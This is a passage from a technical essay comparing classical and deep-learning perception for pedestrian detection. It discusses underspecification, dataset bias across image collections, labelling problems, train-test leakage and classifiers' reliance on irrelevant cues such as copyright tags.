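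The spread between the networks is the evidence for underspecification, because a flaw that the training data made unavoidable would have affected all of them equally. But for a safety engineer, the average loss of 56 points is a much bigger problem than the differences between seeds.

Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter the output, can vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and worst. A developer who trains one network and checks only its accuracy could end up with either the most or the least robust one.

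D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect an eye disease in images of the retina, again varying only the random starting point. The networks' scores differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

None of this requires a deep network. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

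β − 1/D

and the early data reveal only this difference. A rate of 0.7 per day with 2 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.25 with 20 days. The two versions fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that about 5% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 48%.

Another example uses linear models, which are closer to the classifier in a HOG detector. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together, so a model can use one in place of another with little effect on its standard test score. The models did about equally well on British people, the group they were trained on. Their results varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and how well a model did on British people was only weakly related to how well it did on the others (a rank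 correlation of 0.135).

These models differed in their features, however, not in their random seed. A standard linear support vector machine has a single best set of weights for a given set of training windows, so retraining a HOG detector with another seed should produce the same detector, unless the seed also affects which background windows go into the training set. Deep networks have many good solutions, and the seed helps determine which one training finds. The two designs therefore differ in their sensitivity to the starting weights.

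Equally good models can disagree about which features matter for a prediction, and this happens with at least one older method as well as with neural networks. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained models to predict a car's actions from a symbolic description of the objects around it. They trained 100 sets of boosted decision trees, an older method that combines many small trees, and the results were within 2% of each other. They also selected 32 neural networks with similar scores. The models in both groups disagreed about which features mattered. Spieker and colleagues suspect that the ambiguity comes from the problem itself, and they trace the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who described it in 2001. Their models receive objects that another system has already detected, so the study does not show how much two pedestrian detectors would differ.

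The two meanings of "underspecified" are related. Spanfelner and colleagues had already observed that any implementation that handles the example data correctly is "basically correct" from the software designer's point of view. D'Amour and colleagues showed how differently such implementations can behave. One problem can still occur without the other. A support vector machine may give the same answer every time it is trained, even though nobody has specified what a pedestrian looks like. Hand-tuned rules can have both problems. Many combinations of thresholds would probably have given correct warnings for all 12 staged falls on the Carnegie Mellon bus, and those combinations might have behaved differently with real passengers.

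D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing tests around the needs of each application and using them to choose between models with equal scores. In effect, this adds to the specification after training. The same method would work equally well for choosing between two sets of hand-tuned thresholds.

### Recent attempts to specify perception

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to fill the gap, though there is some disagreement about its cause. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) notes that safety standards presuppose exhaustive requirements, which are often not feasible for AI perception. It attributes this to the use of learned correlations in place of deterministic logic. But its example is pedestrian detection, which has to work across many postures and visual conditions, and anyone writing rules by hand would face the same variety.

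Nolte, Salem and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and MAN, separate the two causes more carefully in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025). They argue that uncertainty about the open world affects a driving system however engineers build it, while questions about class labels and dataset coverage are specific to AI. Their definition of AI includes every method that learns from data, so a HOG detector would count as AI.

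The 2012 analysis gives the example of a car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The specification does not mention that hidden areas may contain people, so the car goes too fast to stop. This omission is dangerous whether the software uses rules or a neural network. Once engineers notice it, they can require the car to allow for hidden pedestrians. If the perception component learns from data, they can also require labelled examples of hidden areas in its training set. Much the same gap appears in ISO's 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, which, as Nolte and colleagues point out, assumes that system-level requirements already exist and does not explain how to connect them to the AI component.

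Part of the specification has moved into the instructions for people who label images. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people from companies and research institutes about these instructions. Some were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. An instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object also led to different interpretations. One data scientist said that guidelines could not be both concise and complete, and a quality expert found that attempts to define unusual cases kept revealing more exceptions. It is therefore hard to write a complete definition for labellers, just as it is for programmers. Labellers can at least use common sense where the instructions are incomplete, but they may reach different answers.

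Requirements also go out of date. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) concludes from 16 interviews that requirements documents often fall behind when developers retrain a model or replace a sensor, until they no longer describe what the system does. This can happen with hand-written software too, but retraining probably makes it easier, because it can change the system's behaviour without anyone editing a rule.

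Another approach is to specify the tests instead of the object. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) pairs a learned pedestrian detector with a braking controller that follows written logic, and states the safety requirements in a form that a simulator can check. This makes the requirements on the whole system explicit without defining a pedestrian in pixels, but the tests cover only the conditions the simulator can reproduce. Abrecht and colleagues prefer recordings from varied real conditions to test tracks or synthetic images, partly because real recordings include details that nobody thought to specify.

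Hüger wants separate results for difficult conditions, and the prototype of this method identifies them with hand-written measures. It recognises night by the average brightness and the share of dark pixels, and a crowd by the number of people detected. These measures are deductive models in the 2012 analysis's sense, and they can be oversimplified. If a black lorry fills the view in daylight, the image could count as night. If the detector misses most of a crowd, the image might not count as crowded.

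### Is a wrong rule better than no rule?

A defender of older methods could reply that a hand-written rule is at least explicit, so even if it is wrong, colleagues can read, criticise and correct it before the car goes on sale.

Spanfelner and colleagues partly support this. They say that engineers can analyse an oversimplified model in advance and estimate the damage it might do, but cannot do this for an underspecified model, even in theory, because it is complete only after tuning. Engineers can also measure the risk of an explicit rule by examining its assumption. If they know that their radar brake ignores height, for example, they can work out how often a can will fool it. With a deep network, they mostly have to run the system and count its errors.

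The airbag case shows how little an explicit rule may help in practice, because engineers knew about the danger and revised the software twice without removing it. According to the Bundesgerichtshof, BMW recalled the previous model in 1999 because side airbags had gone off by mistake in Mexico and the United States, and gave those cars new software. The car in the lawsuit had a further revised version, and its airbags still went off. The lower court accepted that BMW could trust the revision, but the Bundesgerichtshof overturned that decision and sent the case back, partly because mistakenly believing that one has fixed a known danger is not a sufficient excuse.

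Many hand-written rules are also harder to review than they look. A colleague can judge whether people will appear between 0.5 and 3 metres above the ground, but a detection threshold is much harder to judge if someone adjusted it until the recorded examples came out right, because those examples are its only justification. Spanfelner and colleagues group this kind of manual tuning with machine learning.

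The reply is therefore strongest for rules that follow from a reason someone can state, and weak for thresholds found by trial and error. It also concerns how easily engineers can find a mistake, not whether the specification is complete. Someone who reads that an emergency brake ignores height may think of the drinks can. Engineers get no such hint from reading the weights of a deep network, so they may learn about the can only if one turns up in the test data.

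## Dataset bias: the 2011 experiment and its 2024 repeat

When a detector learns from labelled images instead of a written definition, what it can recognise depends on which images people collected. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the collected data and the world in which the system will operate. Abrecht and colleagues list it among the concerns specific to deep learning, but the best-known experiment on it used hand-designed features and support vector machines.

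### Name That Dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether a program could tell which of twelve well-known research datasets a single image came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the program could only guess, and would be right about 8% of the time.

The 2011 experiment used 1,000 training images from each dataset and tested four kinds of hand-designed image description, including tiny thumbnails and counts of recurring HOG patterns. A linear support vector machine, the type of classifier used in the HOG pedestrian detector, learned to identify which dataset an image came from. The best version identified the correct dataset for 39% of new images, and its accuracy kept improving with more training data.

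Some of this is unsurprising, because some datasets had more city streets and others had more landscapes or single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the images of five datasets. The classifier still identified the source correctly 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This may be because the datasets showed cars differently. Side views were especially common in one, another contained many racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car.

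### Detectors on unfamiliar images

The danger of dataset bias is that a detector trained on one dataset may fail on another, not that the datasets can be told apart. Torralba and Efros tested this with six datasets and two kinds of object, cars and people. They used the HOG detector of Dalal and Triggs for detection (finding each object in an image) and a different support vector machine for classification (deciding whether an image contains the object). They scored both tasks by average precision, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 100.

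| Task | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the others | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car classification | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48.5% |
| Car detection | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38.1% |
| Person classification | 43.7 | 23.4 | 46.5% |
| Person detection | 71.1 | 45.6 | 35.9% |

The drops in the table follow from the scores. For car detection, the paper prints 48%, which does not match its own averages.

The averages also make the problem look somewhat worse than it was for the better datasets. The person detector trained on Caltech-101, a collection of mostly centred objects, scored 100 on its own test images and 22.7 on the others. If Caltech-101 and MSRC, another easy dataset, are excluded, the average person-detection score falls from 63.0 on a detector's own dataset to 48.0 on the others, a drop of 24%. One detector did slightly better on the other datasets than on its own, because some of them were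 easier. Small differences mean little, because each detection test used only ten images of the object at a time, repeated 20 times.

Even a 24% drop is large, and it occurred in a HOG detector. Dataset bias is therefore not specific to deep learning.

### Where the bias comes from

Torralba and Efros distinguish four causes:

- **Selection bias** comes from preferring certain kinds of images, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search.
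- **Capture bias** comes from how people take pictures. Photographers tend to put the object in the centre, and almost all the mugs in an image search had their handles on the right.
- **Label bias** comes from vague categories, which lead people to give similar things different names.
- **Negative-set bias** comes from the examples of what the object is not. If these are too uniform, the classifier does not learn to reject the variety of other things in the world.

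The 2011 experiment tested the effect of background examples separately. The test used each dataset's own cars or people but took background examples from all six datasets. Scores for person detection fell by 22%, 15% and 21% on three popular datasets. A pedestrian detector trained on background examples from only one city could have the same problem and mistake another city's bollards or bins for people.

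Adding images from other datasets is an inefficient remedy. Torralba and Efros estimated that one car image from the LabelMe dataset was worth only 0.26 of a car image from the PASCAL dataset for improving performance on PASCAL's test.

### Old and deep features on the same images

*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) compared the eras more directly by describing the same images with both hand-designed features and features from a deep network. The deep features made it easier to tell which dataset an image came from, but their effect on recognising objects depended on the object.

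One of the datasets, ETH80, contained pictures of toy cars. When tested on other datasets, a classifier trained on these pictures lost 83% of its score with the older features and 54% with one set of deep features. For cows from ETH80, the loss was 93% with the older features and 94% with the deep ones.

The raw scores for cows show why it is hard to say whether the problem has grown. The older features scored 29.8 on ETH80 and averaged 2.2 on the other datasets, while the deep features scored 91.9 and 5.6. The deep features did better on unfamiliar images, so a passenger in an unfamiliar city should prefer a detector that uses them. But the gap between the two scores widened from about 28 points to 86, so an engineer who relied on the ETH80 score would overestimate the deep features by much more.

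An old remedy also stopped working. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, trained a support vector machine on several datasets at once and split its weights into two parts:

weights for dataset *i* = shared weights + bias of dataset *i*

Using only the shared weights on a new dataset improved average precision by 2.8% over an ordinary support vector machine trained on the same images. Tommasi and colleagues found that the method did not help with deep features.

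### The 2024 repeat

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the Name That Dataset experiment with three image collections from the web: YFCC, CC and DataComp. All three were meant to be large and diverse, so they should have been hard to tell apart. Liu and He trained a deep network on a million images from each collection, and it named the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who could browse the training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

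A version of the network with only 7,000 parameters, fewer than twice as many as the HOG pedestrian detector has, still reached 72.4%. This is evidence against the idea that networks pick up dataset bias only because they are large.

Liu and He also checked whether the network was just memorising images. They drew three random sets from YFCC, with no real difference between them, and trained the network to tell them apart. It could learn the right answers for 10,000 training images per set, but on new images it did no better than guessing. With the real collections, more training images made the network better at identifying which collection a new image came from, so it must have found patterns that differed between the collections.

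The rise in accuracy from 39% in 2011 to 84.7% in 2024 does not show that dataset bias, or the ability to detect it, has more than doubled, because the 2011 classifier had to choose between twelve datasets and the 2024 network between only three. Two ways of adjusting for this difference give opposite results. The 2011 classifier did better relative to chance, at 4.7 times the accuracy of guessing compared with 2.5 times for the 2024 network. But the 2024 network closed about three quarters of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, compared with about a third for the 2011 classifier.

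Liu and He also used different images, and a thousand times as many per dataset for training. When trained on 10,000 images per dataset without data augmentation, their network scored only 43.2%. The experiment by Tommasi and colleagues is better evidence that deep features reveal more about an image's source, because both kinds of feature came from the same images.

### Content or traces of resizing?

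A network might recognise a collection by what its images show or by technical traces unrelated to their content. Liu and He tried to rule out such traces by adding noise, blurring the images and changing their colours. Accuracy stayed above 75% in all these tests. When they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, it was still 68.4%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these tests missed an important trace left by resizing. The collections' images differ in original size, and resizing them all to the same dimensions leaves subtle marks that depend on that size. Saleknia and Sabokrou fed meaningless computer-generated textures to networks trained on the real collections. The networks classified textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, as DataComp images 75% to 83% of the time.

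They then shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it again, which disrupts the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. In another test, they gave the networks only the difference between each original image and a shrunk and re-enlarged version. Accuracy rose to 88–89%.

Finally, they grouped the images by content without using the collection labels. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The agreement above chance seemed to reflect real differences in subject. For instance, CC had more people and indoor scenes, and YFCC had more outdoor views.

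This shows that the 84.7% accuracy reflects more than differences in content, but those differences may still be larger than the 47% figure implies. Grouping picks up the most prominent differences between images, which may have little to do with their source. The difference images also still contain fine edges, which carry some information about the objects. Even after the extra resizing, accuracy remained far above chance.

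Technical traces may be a problem for driving. Domain mismatch on the Bosch list includes changes of camera and image processing, which leave such traces. A network that can detect these traces may also come to rely on them, as another classifier relied on copyright tags to recognise horses. Neither experiment on web images tested whether a pedestrian detector does this.

### Pedestrians in other cities

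Both older and newer detectors have shown similar losses on driving datasets. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) tested a classical detector that applied decision trees to HOG and colour features. On the Caltech benchmark from Los Angeles, the detector missed 34.8% of pedestrians when trained on Caltech images and 50.2% when trained on INRIA, the set of photographs that Dalal and Triggs published with their method.

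Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) did the same with deep detectors in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, using Caltech and CityPersons, a dataset from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The miss rates below are again averaged over a range of false-alarm settings, and lower is better.

| Detector | Caltech test, trained on Caltech | Caltech test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on Caltech |
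|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, adapted to pedestrians | 8.7% | 21.1% | 15.4% | 46.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, unadapted | 12.2% | 17.6% | 24.1% | 52.4% |
| BGCNet, designed for pedestrians | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| Cascade R-CNN, a general detector | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

Detectors trained on the more varied dataset performed moderately worse when tested on Caltech. Training on Caltech and testing on the more varied dataset gave much worse results, and even the best detector missed more than a third of pedestrians. Caltech averages less than one person per image and contains only 1,273 different people.

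We can't tell from these figures whether deep detectors generalise better to other datasets than the decision trees of 2014, because the training sets and the test labels were different. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) made a fairer comparison in *CityPersons* by training a classical detector and Faster R-CNN on the same data. The deep detector generalised better to other datasets. For pedestrians, deep learning seems to have reduced the problem but not removed it.

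Better data can reduce it further. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on a large collection of surveillance and street images and then on driving images from 31 European cities. The detector had a miss rate of only 2.5% on Caltech without training on any Caltech images, which was lower than the rate of any detector in the table that had trained on Caltech.

*Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists when the training data are narrow. A YOLOv7 detector trained on 6,000 images from KITTI, a German driving dataset, reached an average precision of 88.0 on KITTI but only 11.1 on BDD100K, a more varied American dataset. The same detector scored 67.3 on BDD100K when it was trained on that dataset. The loss was smaller from BDD100K to KITTI, though the paper gives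 two results: 64.1 with 6,000 training images and 49.0 with 8,000. The detectors started from random weights, which probably made the losses larger than they would be with the usual approach of starting from a network already trained on a large general dataset.

That kind of pretraining seems to help. *WHU-Infra3D* (2026) tested detectors for roadside infrastructure and found that ordinary ones lost a lot of accuracy in a city that was not in their training data. A model first trained to connect images with a wide vocabulary of words, then trained further on the task, still performed well there. But more data does not always help. *Descriptor* (2026) compared datasets for detecting people in infrared and colour images and found that models trained on one of the largest did poorly on the others.

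### Thresholds from a few test drives

Hand-written rules aren't trained on labelled examples, so they can't pick up dataset bias that way, but engineers can introduce it when they choose the thresholds. The Carnegie Mellon engineers adjusted their bus warning to staged falls, in which people decide where and how to land, unlike passengers who slip on ice.

Other thresholds in the lidar software may depend on the sensor or the streets. A scanner with fewer beams would leave wider gaps between points, so the distance threshold that groups them might split one person into two. A range of heights chosen to remove the ground on a flat street could leave part of the ground in the data on a steep one. Learned lidar perception has a similar weakness. When Bhowmick and colleagues trained a deep lidar detector on one dataset and tested it on another, its score on KITTI fell from 48.0 to 21.7. They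 attribute such losses to differences in sensor geometry and point density.

A few thresholds can't be fitted to a test drive as closely as 3,780 weights can be fitted to a training set, which limits how much the rules can overfit to unrepresentative streets. But engineers may choose those thresholds from a dozen events instead of thousands of images, which makes overfitting more likely. Nobody seems to have tested rule-based perception across many cities or sensors the way Torralba and Efros tested HOG detectors, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

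Deep detectors also contain numbers that engineers set by hand. Zhang and colleagues made five changes to adapt Faster R-CNN to Caltech. For example, they sized its candidate boxes to match the people in the Caltech training images, and made it scan images in finer steps because most of those people were about 40 pixels wide. Together, the five changes cut the miss rate from 21.0% to 10.3%.

Hasan and colleagues suspect that such changes fit a detector to its benchmark and make it worse in other places. In their test, the adapted version did better than the unadapted one when trained on Caltech, but worse when both were trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech (21.1% against 17.6%). The adapted version was still better in the opposite direction, so the evidence is mixed. If they are right, part of the loss comes from an engineer's choice that suited the available examples, as it does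 in rule-based perception.

Dataset bias therefore fits the category "specific to learning from data", because classical and deep detectors both learn the peculiarities of their training images, while hand-written rules have a related but different problem.

### Labels

Label bias is easier to see in individual images. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, points out that Caltech applies the label "person" to someone walking in an enclosed corridor above the street and to someone sitting down. Neither fits the usual idea of a pedestrian in traffic. Ignoring the person in the corridor may make a detector safer, but it counts as a miss in the test.

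Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid such problems in CityPersons. Their labellers drew a line from the top of each pedestrian's head to a point between the feet, and software turned the line into a box with fixed proportions. They also marked posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as regions to ignore. In some regions, nobody can tell whether a person is present. When the adapted Faster R-CNN stopped treating these regions as background in training, its miss rate on Caltech fell by 1.3 percentage points.

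Badly placed boxes should harm a HOG detector. Its cells are 8 pixels wide, so an 8-pixel error in a box's position moves every edge into a neighbouring cell. The classifier then learns from a blurred average of people. Deep networks also learn from box positions, but these sources do not show whether the same errors harm them more or less than a HOG detector.

Different naming rules explain only a small part of the performance lost between datasets. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested how well Faster R-CNN transfers between two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, using a stricter version of average precision that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the other, though the paper's text and table disagree about which score belongs to which direction. When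 they also accepted labels close in meaning to the correct one, the scores rose only to 0.287 and 0.040.

### Leakage between training and test data

Cross-dataset tests can also reveal that the original scores were inflated. This is likely with video, where the same person appears in many frames. Caltech's images contain 13,674 labelled persons but only 1,273 different people, so each appears about eleven times on average. If developers split the images at random, the same person in the same clothes would often appear in both training and test data. Caltech avoids this by using six recording sessions for training and the other five for testing.

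A subtler kind of leakage can occur even when the training and test sets share no images. Torralba and Efros describe "creeping overfitting", in which researchers repeatedly select the methods that do well on a popular test, so the methods gradually adapt to its peculiarities. They recommend changing the dataset regularly, or keeping the test images secret and limiting how often each team can submit results. Omran and colleagues tuned their classical detectors on the INRIA test set but compared them on Caltech's test images. Using INRIA for both would have made the results look better than they should.

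Leakage probably inflates the scores of deep networks more than those of classical detectors. None of the classical detectors that Omran and colleagues examined was perfect even on its own training images. The network in Liu and He's memorisation test learned arbitrary answers for 30,000 images, so it could repeat those answers for any images that reappeared in a test. But neither team measured the effect of leakage directly, and a linear classifier can also memorise its training images if there are few enough of them. With 3,780 features, it can usually fit any labels for up to 3,781 images.

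### When the world changes

A dataset that represents the streets well today may not in ten years, because it can't include vehicles that don't exist yet. Collecting images in more seasons does help with winter coats and bare trees. The training images in CityPersons come from three seasons, while those in Caltech and KITTI come from one each.

Changes in the street environment over time affect all three designs, because learned weights and hand-written thresholds both stay the same until someone updates them. A tall delivery robot on the pavement could pass the Carnegie Mellon lidar software's tests for size, movement and outline and be classified as a person. An engineer who noticed the mistake could add a rule for robots. With a HOG detector or a deep network, the engineer would have to collect and label pictures of robots, retrain the detector, and check that it still recognised people.

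## Reliance on irrelevant cues: the horse photographs with a copyright tag

Dataset bias can give a classifier a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the data but has no reliable link to the object. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem if the test images contain the same cue. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), Bach, Montavon and colleagues compared an older classifier with a deep network on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. On horses, the older classifier had an average precision of 80.45% and the deep network 81.60%, but the older one often relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

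### Two ways to recognise a horse

The older classifier was a linear support vector machine that used Fisher vectors, which summarise an image with hand-designed features. To compute a Fisher vector, the software describes the edges in many small, overlapping patches of the image and compares the patches with 256 typical patterns found in the training images. For each pattern, it records how strongly the patches match it, how far they differ from it on average, and how much they vary around it.

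*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), a follow-up study by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, explains that the software does this for the whole image, for three strips and for four quarters. It joins the results into one list of about 330,000 numbers, and the support vector machine learns a weight for each number. This system is classical learned perception, like the HOG detector, but it classifies whole photographs instead of small windows.

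The deep network had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Bach and colleagues then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on PASCAL VOC images.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

To find out which parts of an image mattered, Bach and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the classifier's final score and divides it among the inputs that produced it, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share:

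relevance passed from unit *j* to input *i* = relevance of *j* × (contribution of *i* to *j* ÷ all contributions to *j*)

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activity. The first input receives 6 and the second receives 2. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. In the basic method, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the classifier's score. The version for Fisher vectors includes a constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero, so the total only approximates the score. It also spreads each patch's relevance evenly over the patch's pixels, so its heatmaps are coarser than the network's.

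Bach and colleagues checked the Fisher vector heatmaps by altering the regions marked most relevant first. The classifier's score fell faster than when they altered regions in random order, so the heatmaps contained information about which regions mattered to the classifier.

They also measured how much each classifier used the background. PASCAL VOC includes a box around each object, which allowed them to calculate an outside-inside relevance ratio from the positive relevance:

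μ = average relevance per pixel outside the box ÷ average relevance per pixel inside the box

A high μ means the classifier relied heavily on the surroundings. But because μ compares averages, a low value does not mean that most of the relevance fell on the object. If a horse's box fills a tenth of the photograph, μ is 0.5, and every pixel has positive relevance, the area outside the box accounts for about 82% of the total. The box also contains some background, especially around a thin object at an angle.

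### Horses, boats and sheep

The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the deep network, but there were large differences between classes.

| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network | Main cues for Fisher vectors | Main cues for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | Copyright tag, hurdles, some horses and riders | Horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water | Boat |
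| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool texture, some grass | Outline of the sheep |
| Car | 80.96% | 86.30% | Mostly the car | Mostly the car |
| All 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | | |

The Fisher vector classifier relied so heavily on water to recognise boats that a boat in front of the horizon could count as evidence against a boat, because it covered part of the water. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the classifier on an image of a shipwreck on land, it reported an aeroplane. The deep network still found evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline.

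Sheep are a weaker example of a shortcut, because wool is reliably linked to sheep. But the classifier used only the wool's texture and ignored the animal's shape. The outside-inside ratio could not reveal this, because the wool lies inside the box.

For cars, the older classifier made little use of the background. Bach and colleagues explain that cars, bicycles and motorbikes all appear in streets, so a street does not help tell them apart. A classical method can therefore rely mainly on the object when the background is uninformative.

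### Cutting out the tag

Heatmaps suggest what a classifier relies on, but editing the image tests this more directly. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the copyright tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. It also detected a horse in a picture of a sports car on a meadow after they added the tag. Removing the tag from horse images made almost no difference to the deep network.

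The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs, in both the training and the test images. It was a strong cue where it was present, but it appeared in far too few images to explain an average precision of 80%. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps automatically, they found that the classifier also used hurdles and other features of riding competitions, some as unrelated to the animal as the tag, and sometimes the horse and rider.

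### Was depth the reason?

Bach and colleagues conclude that Fisher vector classifiers use context to make up for their lack of depth. Their experiment does not establish this, because the two classifiers they compared also differed in ways other than depth.

The most important difference was the training data. ImageNet includes zebras and sorrel horses, so the network had probably learned useful features of horses before fine-tuning on PASCAL VOC. The fine-tuning used 11,530 photographs from the 2012 edition, while the Fisher vector classifier learned from part of the smaller 2007 edition. If the tag was rarer in the 2012 photographs, the network had less opportunity to learn it. Training a network from scratch on the same 2007 photographs would be a fairer test.

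Lapuschkin and colleagues give this earlier training as one explanation. Another is that the Fisher vector software describes each part of the image separately, which makes it easy to give a high weight to something that always appears in the same corner.

Some neural networks have the same weakness. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports training a simple three-layer network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes and failed when the positions changed. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image. Whether a network takes a shortcut can therefore depend as much on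 its design as on its depth.

Image resolution may explain the result for sheep. Bach and colleagues note that wool is harder to detect at low resolution. The network received images of 227 by 227 pixels, while the Fisher vector software worked on images up to 480 pixels long. Geirhos and colleagues report that standard deep networks usually rely strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. In one example, a network classifies a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. The network's attention to outlines in the sheep photographs is therefore not typical of deep networks.

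Heatmaps also cannot fully rule out shortcuts. *Lost in Context* (2024) gives an example in which the heatmap highlights a sofa although the lakeside around it influenced the prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed a shortcut in their own network when they inspected its heatmaps by eye. The network needed square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the edge pixels. In aeroplane photographs, this usually added plain blue areas, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. They found the problem by grouping the heatmaps automatically, and changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

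### The network's own copyright tags

Deep networks can also learn to rely on tags. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have Chinese watermarks. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 popular networks trained on ImageNet, and nearly all had outputs that responded to such watermarks. The affected classes included monitors, brooms and aprons as well as cartons, and GoogLeNet had 285 of them out of 1,000. The training that may have protected the horse classifier from one tag could therefore have made it sensitive to another.

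These responses can persist when developers adapt a network to a new task. Bykov and colleagues greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on the watermarks by ignoring the 0.5% of the network's final features that responded most strongly to them. Ignoring up to 10% of the features had no significant effect on the classifier's accuracy.

But shortcuts don't depend on such pretraining. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes a network that identified military vehicles in radar images 73.3% of the time after the researchers blanked out the vehicle and most of its surroundings. A small network trained from scratch showed the same effect. On a second dataset, a network given only the background was right 75.6% of the time in the scenes used for training, but 6.9% in new ones.

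Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut learning as an old phenomenon and cite earlier research on dataset bias. They add that deep learning has led to the discovery of subtler cues, including fine patterns almost invisible to people. Someone who looked carefully through the horse photographs could have noticed the copyright tag, but would probably not have noticed a pattern of that kind.

### Traffic signs and road scenes

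Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of reliance in traffic-sign recognition. For *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, they generated two versions of a set of images showing 82 kinds of German sign. In one version, each sign stood in its usual surroundings, such as the countryside for a wildlife warning. In the other, they chose town or country at random. They trained three types of deep network on each version.

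Networks trained with the usual surroundings mostly gave more weight to the background than those trained with random surroundings. In the largest network, on frontal views, one heatmap method assigned 63.3% of the relevance to the sign after training with the usual surroundings and 65.9% after training with random ones. A second method gave the opposite result for this pair, but its results matched the first method's in most of the other comparisons.

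The effect on accuracy was very small. The largest network, trained with the usual surroundings, correctly classified 99.88% of signs in such surroundings and 99.80% in random ones. The same type of network trained with random surroundings reached 99.83% on the random ones, so the shortcut caused about 15 extra errors in 49,200 images. The effect may have been small because the sign itself was usually readable and the background only indicated town or country, which is a much less useful cue than a tag found almost exclusively on horse photographs.

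Sielemann and colleagues also warn against treating attention to the background as a defect, because a network has to distinguish a sign from its background to recognise the sign's shape. Networks trained on signs of only one shape did not need to do this, and they gave less weight to the background.

Changing the background can matter much more in object detection. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed objects from everyday photographs on other natural backgrounds. Five deep detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects than in the original images, with the largest increase for Faster R-CNN. The editing may have caused some of these misses, but the researchers found similar behaviour in unedited photographs.

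They did not test an older detector, so the result does not show that the problem has grown. A HOG detector might have been less affected, because a tag in the corner of a photograph would lie outside the window around the horse. Faster R-CNN filters the whole image first, so objects and scenery outside a box can influence the result for that box. The horse experiment could not show this difference, because both of its classifiers processed more than the object's immediate surroundings.

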